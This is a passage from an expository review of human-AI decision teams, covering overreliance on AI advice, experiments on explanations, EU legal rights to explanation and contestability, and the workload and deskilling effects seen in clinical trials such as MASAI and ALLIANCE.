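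Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI might have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and did not know whether anyone had validated the system. Clinicians also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The evidence each physician saw was also noisy. With the numbers of patients treated in the first experiment, chance alone would often make recovery rates in the two classes differ by ten points or more.

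Deference is a weaker explanation for the results of the second experiment, where physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and most of these patients recovered anyway. Some physicians may have reported how many treated patients recovered, since the average ratings for the "high sensitivity" class were close to 70 in both experiments. That would explain why they overrated a useless drug, but not why they rated it differently for the two classes.

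The experiments cannot show that physicians deferred because the label came from an AI, since they did not compare it with a label from another source. Members of the public had made similar mistakes in an earlier version of the task, which did not emphasise AI. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

### Whether the person is a safeguard

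In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians oversaw an AI and could have overruled every classification, but they often passed its errors on to their patients. People often defend human-AI teams on the grounds that the person will catch such errors, and Vinas and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI systems in high-risk areas such as healthcare.

Whether people catch a failure depends partly on how visible it is. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a defect that passed the check. When the check failed, participants readily identified the faulty code, though the check had already alerted them to the defect. They often missed defects that passed it, because they ran only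 general checks or misread the evidence of a problem, yet they remained highly confident.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an early pilot study of 50 general practitioners. Wrong AI advice about skin lesions lowered their rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

People also need evidence of their own to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where the participant had not watched the relevant part of the video. Such questions accounted for 45% of the answers for short videos and 60% for long ones.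 A clinician who reads only an AI's summary of a scan would similarly have nothing to check the summary against.

People who can't check an answer themselves may still learn from its consequences. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with a language model that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, so participants had not learned which model to trust. Five conversations were enough for people to adapt when they had feedback.

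A person who resists wrong advice may also reject good advice. Shaoshan Liu compared people judging art with professionals judging skin conditions, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology:

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Correct before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 66.6% | 85.1% |
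| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The dermatology professionals lost less accuracy to wrong advice, but they also used good advice much less. In the art task, the people who were least misled by wrong advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. They seem to have resisted advice in general rather than detected mistakes.

A model's help can be worthwhile overall and still create new errors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries. With a language model's help, their most common error fell from 88 instances to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings went from right to wrong, mainly in borderline categories. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but it could not call the physicians a reliable check on the model in borderline cases.

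A hospital can test clinicians' review of AI advice by mixing known wrong answers with ordinary cases and recording how many mistakes clinicians catch and how much correct advice they reject. It also needs to record their answers before they see the advice. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu reanalysed, people were right 45.7% of the time after wrong advice, but they had been right only 47.3% of the time before it, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the cases. The hospital should repeat the test from time to time, because clinicians who rarely work unaided may lose the skill they need to notice a mistake.

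## Explainability: reasons for users and for the people affected

A clinician might catch more of an AI's mistakes if its advice came with reasons. Researchers can test this instrumental case for explanations by comparing how accurate teams are with and without them. An independent case for explanations doesn't depend on accuracy, so such comparisons can't test it. A bank that refuses someone a loan may owe that person its reasons and a way to challenge them, even if giving reasons never improves its decisions.

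### Kinds of explanation

Suppose that an AI advises a loan officer to reject an application. The officer might see any of these:

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Existing debts lowered the score most, and steady employment raised it |
| Rule | The AI rejects nearly all similar applicants with debts above €20,000 |
| Similar case | A past applicant with almost the same details did not repay |
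| Counterfactual | With €3,000 less debt, the AI would have recommended approval |
| Narrative | A paragraph argues that the applicant can't afford the repayments |

These are local explanations, which each explain a single prediction. Global explanations, such as the bias charts in the parole experiment, describe the whole model.

LIME, a common feature attribution method, doesn't need access to the model's internals. It creates many slightly altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, with the weights serving as the explanation. A negative weight on debt means that, for applicants like this one, more debt lowers the score. Another method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to assign each feature a share of the prediction.

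### Whether explanations improve decisions

In experiments with reviews and law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues showed all the teams the AI's recommendation and confidence, and gave some of them explanations too. On the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, either for its own answer only or for both possible answers. On the admission questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

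No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

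The two effects can cancel out, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an AI is right on 84 reviews out of 100, and explanations make people accept 2% more of its correct answers and 10% more of its wrong ones. The team gains about 1.7 correct answers and loses 1.6. If the AI were right on 95 reviews, the team would gain 1.9 and lose only 0.5. Explanations that merely persuade can therefore look helpful when the AI is much more accurate than the person, as it was in most of the earlier studies.

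Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both answers only when the AI was relatively unsure. In each set of 50 reviews, the half on which the AI was less confident contained 7 of its 8 mistakes. People followed the AI less on these reviews, but doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Language models can now write much more fluent explanations, but the results are similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not make them more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was in cases where the AI was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

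*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, although their confidence rose. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have gained far more by following it. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the explanation.

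*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The result was only just significant on a one-sided test, so the true effect could be close to zero. People overruled wrong advice about as often as before, which is encouraging, but the experiment found no clear evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

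These small or absent effects match the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Roughly half of its results came from teams that had explanations, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

Showing people the underlying evidence may be more useful than explaining the AI's answer. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the evidence, while those who relied on it more tended to use its explanations. But careful people may be more likely to read the evidence, so this doesn't show that evidence makes people more careful.

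### What an explanation could add

Researchers often judge explanations by how closely they match the model or how well users can predict its output. Guo and colleagues argue that these properties are only weakly related to whether explanations improve decisions. They propose first checking how much improvement is possible, then measuring the improvement directly.

The argument begins with an ideal decision-maker who sees the whole loan application and knows exactly how its contents relate to repayment. An explanation can't help this person because software produces it from the application and the AI's prediction, so it adds no information. For the same reason, the AI's prediction is useless to an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the AI sees. Explanations can help real people only by making up for their limitations, such as overlooking an important detail.

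Guo and colleagues therefore define three quantities:

theoretic value = ideal payoff with the case − ideal payoff without it

complementary value = ideal payoff with the case − ideal payoff knowing only people's unexplained decisions

behavioural value = people's payoff with explanations − people's payoff without them

For example, suppose an ideal decision-maker would judge 50% of reviews correctly without reading them, 95% after reading them, and 90% knowing only what ordinary people had decided. The theoretic value is 45 points (95 − 50), but the complementary value is only 5 (95 − 90). People's decisions already reflect most of the available information, so explanations can add little.

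This helps explain the results on the beer and book reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed them and found that most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

People were poor at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, which left more room for improvement. Highlights raised accuracy by 10 points and similar examples by 8, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7. Random highlights give no reasons, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as a greater willingness to follow the AI.

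In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman also criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer follows an AI that is right 90% of the time, but this time it is wrong. The definition counts this as over-reliance, even if following the AI was the most sensible choice given the available information. Reliance patterns have the same limitation. They show how often a team goes wrong, but a single bad outcome doesn't prove that the person used the AI badly.

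### Evidence for and against

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different kind of support called evaluative AI. The system identifies the most likely options and lets the user explore the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. A clinician might learn that two diseases are plausible, then examine which symptoms support or count against each. Miller argues that this is closer to how people make decisions, and that people barely engage with explanations of an answer they have already received.

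Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of this proposal. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. They worked with one of five kinds of support:

- no AI
- the AI's recommendation
- evidence for and against
- both the recommendation and the evidence
- buttons that revealed the evidence on request

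The last of these was closest to Miller's idea. Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 for an income above the median and 0 otherwise. A participant who always answered 50% would score 0.25 and earn no bonus, while one who answered perfectly would earn £6. Participants with the buttons did not perform significantly better and engaged only superficially with the evidence.

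Kornowicz describes an experiment by Le and colleagues that had a better result. People classified house prices as low, medium or high, and those who saw evidence for the different options but no recommendation made better decisions in no more time. They saw some evidence without having to ask for it.

The income task was a limited test of Miller's proposal because it had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Each participant also made only four estimates, which gives a noisy measure of skill. A diagnostic task with several plausible diseases would be a better test, especially with clinicians who know how to weigh the evidence.

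### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) explains that Article 22 allows them only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. Even then, the person affected can ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

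Article 15(1)(h) also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, expressly mentions an explanation of an individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute among scholars over whether these provisions together create a right to explanation.

The rule can cover human-AI teams despite the word "solely". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender therefore can't count on avoiding the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

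In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation must contain. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

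The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

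Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies more directly to human-AI teams, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

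The right under Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, but the critical infrastructure systems on that list are excluded. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Diagnostic AI regulated as a medical device normally falls under Annex I instead of Annex III, so most patients could not use Article 86 to ask about a clinician's AI.

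Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Until those rules apply, an organisation could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

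A legal right to an explanation also doesn't guarantee an honest one. Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike Luxburg, who pointed out that a lender may not want applicants to know the real reason for a rejection. Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, so the lender could choose one that is technically accurate but hides something important. The Court's requirement to describe the procedure actually applied should make this harder, but only if someone can check that the description is accurate.

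### From an explanation to a successful challenge

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. A rejected applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision and tries to change their circumstances, perhaps by paying off a debt. An applicant who contests the decision argues that it was wrong.

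Ordinary explanations are better suited to recourse than to showing that a decision was wrong. Suppose the bank rejects an applicant who earns €30,000 but would have approved them at €30,100. If applicants this similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. A LIME explanation might also show that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That suggests an error somewhere in the model, but doesn't show that this rejection was wrong.

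Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a bank's decision by the bank's own standards. One is evidence of incorrect data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Applicants could find these errors if they could see their data and test corrected values in the model. Another is relevant information that the model does not use. For example, a student whom an algorithm has flagged for cheating could produce drafts of the essay.

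The third is disagreement between equally good models. A bank could usually have trained many models on the same data that were about equally accurate. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models would reject an applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision the applicant's data supports, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

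This is weaker evidence than it seems. The 30% applies only before anyone knows which model the bank chose. Once we know the bank's model is one of the 70, the decision is wrong only if approval was correct, and the calculation doesn't give the probability of that. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a loan officer to review the decision, but not enough by itself to approve the loan.

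Having a person make the final decision can make it harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the applicant then also needs to know how that person used the model's recommendation. If the loan officer rejected the application for some other reason, even a perfect explanation of the model's score would not explain the rejection. But an officer can consider new evidence that the model cannot use.

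### Measuring explanations and challenges

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model. For LIME, researchers can measure it as the average squared difference between the model's scores and those of the weighted sum on similar applications, with zero being a perfect match. If the model gives three applicants scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and the weighted sum gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, the result is about 0.004.

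A faithful explanation of the AI may still misrepresent the team's decision. A bank could check the reasons loan officers give by showing them pairs of files that differ only in the factor they cited. If an officer says that debt decided the case but makes the same decision when the debt is removed, the explanation is doubtful.

Researchers can measure how well users understand an AI by asking them to predict its answers to new cases, with and without explanations. But someone who can predict a wrong answer may still not recognise that it is wrong, so researchers should also test whether users notice known wrong answers mixed in with ordinary cases, as a hospital might test its clinicians.

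Contestability needs a different kind of measurement. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applications, and independent reviewers later find that 100 of the rejections were unjustified:

| | Unjustified rejections | Justified rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 |
| Applicant challenged | 40 | 60 |
| Bank reversed its decision | 30 | 6 |

Justified challenges succeeded 75% of the time. But the bank corrected only 30% of its unjustified rejections, because most of those applicants never challenged them. A report that gave only the overall success rate of 36% would omit both figures. A bank could randomly assign applicants different explanations and see which ones lead to more justified challenges and more corrections without increasing mistaken reversals.

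The reviewers would also have to examine unchallenged decisions. They could not check a rejection by seeing whether the applicant repaid, because rejected applicants never receive the loan. They would have to judge whether the available evidence justified each rejection, and their judgements could be wrong too.

### Trusting a reliable system without explanations

Some people argue that a good record can justify trusting an AI even if nobody can explain its answers, a view that computational reliabilism develops in detail. A reader replying to Hullman's post described a similar position on high-stakes medicine, that researchers should test AI in well-designed clinical trials instead of trying to explain it. The experiments on explanations give this view some support. For a clinician who wants the right diagnosis, good evidence of how often an AI is right may be more useful than a persuasive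 explanation of its answer.

The main reply is that people can't tell from a record of reliability whether the decision about them was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes the information that justifies using a model on a population from the information individuals need to understand and act on decisions about them. A lender that is right 98% of the time still makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 applications, and its record doesn't show which decisions were wrong. An applicant whose file contains someone else's debt needs to see the file to find the error.

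This reply justifies giving applicants a way to challenge decisions, but not necessarily full transparency about the model. The lender could let applicants inspect their data, test corrected values and present new evidence to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Neither the applicants nor the lender would need to understand how the model works internally.

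## Time, workload and human skill

A loan officer needs time to check an AI's advice and to consider a rejected applicant's new evidence. A clinician who spends two more minutes on every scan may catch a few more errors but will see fewer patients. To decide whether avoiding those errors is worth the time, a hospital has to express both in the same unit.

### Subtracting the cost of a gain

Ferrario and colleagues turn their proposal to subtract costs from the gain into a two-step measure:

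gross gain = min( loss(person), loss(AI) ) − loss(team)

net gain = gross gain − λ × cost of interaction

The cost can include minutes of review, second opinions, audits, paperwork and delays to other work. The conversion rate, λ, is the smallest improvement the institution would accept in return for one unit of cost. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient if the net gain is positive.

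Suppose an AI is wrong in 8% of 1,000 cases, the human-AI team is wrong in 7%, and the clinician alone does worse than either. Working with the AI takes the clinician two minutes per case. The team makes 10 fewer errors than the AI alone and uses about 33 hours of the clinician's time, so it avoids about 0.3 errors per hour. If the hospital's λ is 0.2 errors per hour, the net gain is 10 − 0.2 × 33.3, or about 3.3 errors. If λ is 0.4, the net gain is about −3.3 errors, and the hospital would do better to spend the time elsewhere.

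The loss and the cost must both be totals or both be averages per case. If a hospital divided an average loss by a total cost, the same team would seem half as efficient after handling twice as many cases.

### Setting the conversion rate

An institution may already have a rule that implies a value for λ. If a hospital adds a second reader only where this prevents at least one error for every five hours of work, its λ is 0.2. Ferrario and colleagues also suggest borrowing from health economics, where health services set a limit on what they will pay for an extra year of healthy life. If the limit is €30,000 and avoiding a typical error preserves a hundredth of a healthy year, avoiding that error is worth €300. If an hour of a clinician's time costs €60, λ is 60 / 300, or 0.2 errors per hour. Where neither method works, the institution could consult experts, patients and oversight bodies,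 and record its reasons so that others can audit them.

Ferrario and colleagues expect λ to be higher in high-risk institutions such as hospitals, because interaction is expensive there. But errors in hospitals are also more harmful, which lowers λ. If avoiding an error were worth €600 instead of €300, λ would fall to 0.1, and the hospital should be willing to spend twice as long preventing each error. Whether a hospital's λ is higher than a training centre's depends on how scarce its staff are compared with how much harm its errors do.

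### Two gaps in the measure

Ferrario and colleagues define the gain only for teams that pass the relative accuracy test, so a team that is slightly less accurate than its better member gets no score, however much work it saves. They also do not specify the baseline for the cost. The two minutes in the example are extra time if the alternative is the AI alone, but if the clinician alone would take five minutes, the team saves three.

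Both problems disappear if the hospital adds the cost of staff time to the errors of every option, including the person alone and the AI alone. The table does this for the team above and for a second team that fails the relative accuracy test. It covers 1,000 cases, assumes that the clinician alone takes five minutes per case, and counts each staff-hour as 0.2 errors:

| | Errors | Staff-hours | Errors plus cost of time |
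|---|---|---|---|
| First team: clinician alone | 100 | 83 | 117 |
| First team: AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| First team: together | 70 | 33 | 77 |
| Second team: clinician alone | 60 | 83 | 77 |
| Second team: AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Second team: together | 62 | 33 | 69 |

The first team still leads its AI by 3.3 errors. The second team makes two more errors than the clinician but saves 50 hours, so it is the best option at this conversion rate. A full comparison would also include the price of the software and the cost of monitoring it.

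### Fewer readings in breast screening

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in the Swedish breast-screening programme, had saving labour as a main aim. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's results for detection and workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard reading.

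In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only at the end of their reading.

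The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report these figures, which make up the last three rows of the table:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
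| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists working with AI made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. Because both workload and detection improved, a clinic choosing between reading with and without AI does not have to weigh workload against detection. The trial cannot show whether the teams achieved complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. The measure of net gain therefore cannot be applied to this use of AI, which is one of the best tested in medicine.

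The radiologists seem to have contributed a great deal. They recalled only 2.1% of women for further tests, although the software rated 7.2% as high-risk (a score of 10). They had instructions to recall the 1.2% of women rated as extra-high risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled fewer than four in ten of them. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

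Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises with every additional detection, even of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Standard reading might have caught some of the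 additional cancers at the next round, when treatment might be harder. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Hernström and colleagues counted the readings, not the time they took. Each AI-supported reading would have to take about 80% longer than a standard one to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely. Any financial saving also depends on the price of the software, and the economic analysis was still under way when they reported these results. The trial took place in Sweden, where recall rates are low, and tested one AI product on images from one make of machine.

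### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with EU certification for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and randomly gave half of them the system. Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports, first unaided and then with help. The other half could use any resource they liked except language models, according to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the accuracy of the first answers:

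| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The AI alone was also right 33.3% of the time. Because the team only tied with the AI, it fails the strict form of the relative accuracy test, and Ferrario and colleagues' measure gives no value for the system, even though the system cut the time per case by more than half. That would save about 31 hours over 1,000 cases.

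But the trial doesn't show that this time was saved without losing accuracy. With about 120 diagnoses in each group, the true difference in accuracy could easily be ten percentage points in either direction, and neither accuracy difference in the table is statistically significant. A loss of ten points would mean 100 more errors per 1,000 cases, or about three for every hour saved, which few hospitals would accept. A larger trial would need to set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers.

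Physicians may also have saved some of this time by checking less. In the group with Prof. Valmed, average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Exploratory analyses suggested that these physicians relied on the system too much, and only 36% of them found its mistakes easy to correct. The study covered only three diseases, all from case reports, so the results may not apply to ordinary patients.

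AI can also make people slower but more accurate. In an earlier randomised trial by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), medical students with a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. This is a clear case of complementarity, but students with the model took an average of 505 seconds per case, against 287 for those using conventional resources, which adds about an hour for every 17 cases. Students may have had more to gain than physicians from reading and questioning the model's answers.

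Small time savings may not matter. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, a randomised study, doctors with AI support decided 12% faster even though they had more information to review. This saved 10 seconds, which the researchers thought might make no practical difference. A clinic can use saved time only if it adds up to enough to see another patient or talk longer with the current one.

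### When doctors stop using the system

A system saves no time if staff stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

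Over the four weeks, use of the system fell from 68% to 30%. It also fell within shifts, as the odds that a physician would open the system dropped by 28% with each additional hour on duty. At that rate, a physician who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the system, but that difference could be due to chance. Low use would make any real benefit hard to detect. If the system saved ten minutes whenever a physician opened it, but physicians opened it for only 30% of patients, it would save an average of three minutes per patient.

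Yesil plausibly attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, but the later hours of a shift may also bring longer queues or different patients, and the researchers could not randomly assign how long a physician had been working. The decline over the four weeks might instead reflect fading novelty, or physicians learning where the system was useful. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Lower use would be sensible if physicians chose well when to use the system, but if they stopped because opening it took too much effort, it was not helping them when they were busiest.

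A hospital should report how often staff use an AI system and measure its benefit across all patients, including those for whom nobody used it. Comparing patients for whom physicians used the system with the rest would be misleading, because physicians choose when to use it.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

The opposite worry is that doctors will use AI so regularly that they get worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the doctors' clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000.

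A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Once a clinic has AI, doctors may also save it for patients they think most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the others. Sánchez classifies the result as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

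Even if AI did cause the whole fall, it could still be worth using. Sánchez also describes two randomised trials of AI during colonoscopy. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If a clinic gained as much as in these trials whenever it used AI and lost six percentage points whenever it didn't, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 30% of procedures with the larger gain, or 40% with the smaller one. This is a rough guide because the studies involved different clinics and patients. The loss would matter more at a clinic whose AI often breaks down or whose doctors also work somewhere without it.

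Loss of skill could also distort trials. In MASAI, the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, and the trial would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If they had become better readers by learning from the AI's marks, the trial would have understated the benefit. There is no direct evidence of either effect, but assigning each radiologist to one method throughout a trial would avoid the problem.

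### Learning to work with AI

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the MASAI radiologists learned how to work with the software. An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women had found about 20% more cancers with AI support, compared with 29% in the full trial. These figures imply roughly 60% more cancers with AI support among the last quarter of women. By then the radiologists were used to the software, and follow-up tests on the women they recalled had shown them when it was right. But the last quarter had so few cancers that chance could explain why the difference grew.

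Becoming better at using AI is different from learning the underlying skill. Roemer and colleagues tested students while they had access to the language model, so the results show how much it helped them but not what they could do afterwards. To measure learning, researchers would have to test both groups again on new cases without the model.

They would also have to assign people at random to learn with or without AI. *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis* is a retrospective study of 72 interns in an emergency department who had learned mainly from AI, mainly from textbooks or from both. Each contributed ten clinical decisions. Any difference between the groups could come from the interns rather than the method, since someone who consults both a textbook and an AI may be more diligent. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either.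 Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, worries that doctors' ability to think without help may weaken. At a conference covered in Shahaf's (2026) *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans Make More Mistakes"), Shelly proposed designing the system to leave one step of each decision to the doctor. This might keep doctors in practice, though it would use some of the time the system saves.

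Clinics could instead set aside some cases for unaided work. Based on the MASAI figures, if radiologists read one in ten examinations by the standard method, AI would reduce the number of readings by about 40% instead of 44%. Radiologists would also find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened than if they used AI for everyone. A screening programme could justify that only if unaided reading prevented at least as much harm as it caused, for example by helping radiologists catch the software's mistakes or keep working safely when it fails.

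## Where the criteria conflict

A screening programme that has its radiologists read some examinations without AI keeps them in practice but misses a few more cancers. Other criteria can conflict in the same way, and the longest-running arguments are about whether improving fairness, robustness or explainability reduces accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from AI models working alone, and adding a person can change the result.

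### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a hospital has four ways of reading scans. For each, it measures the number of errors and the gap in error rates between two groups of patients:

| Option | Errors per 1,000 scans | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 |
| B | 52 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 2 |
| D | 58 | 5 |

The hospital has no reason to choose D, because B has fewer errors and a smaller gap. The other three options form the Pareto frontier, which *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) describes as the set of models that nobody can improve in fairness or accuracy without worsening the other. Narrowing the gap adds more errors in some parts of the frontier than in others. Moving from A to B adds 2 errors and narrows the gap by 5 points, while moving from B to C adds 8 errors and narrows it by only 1 point.

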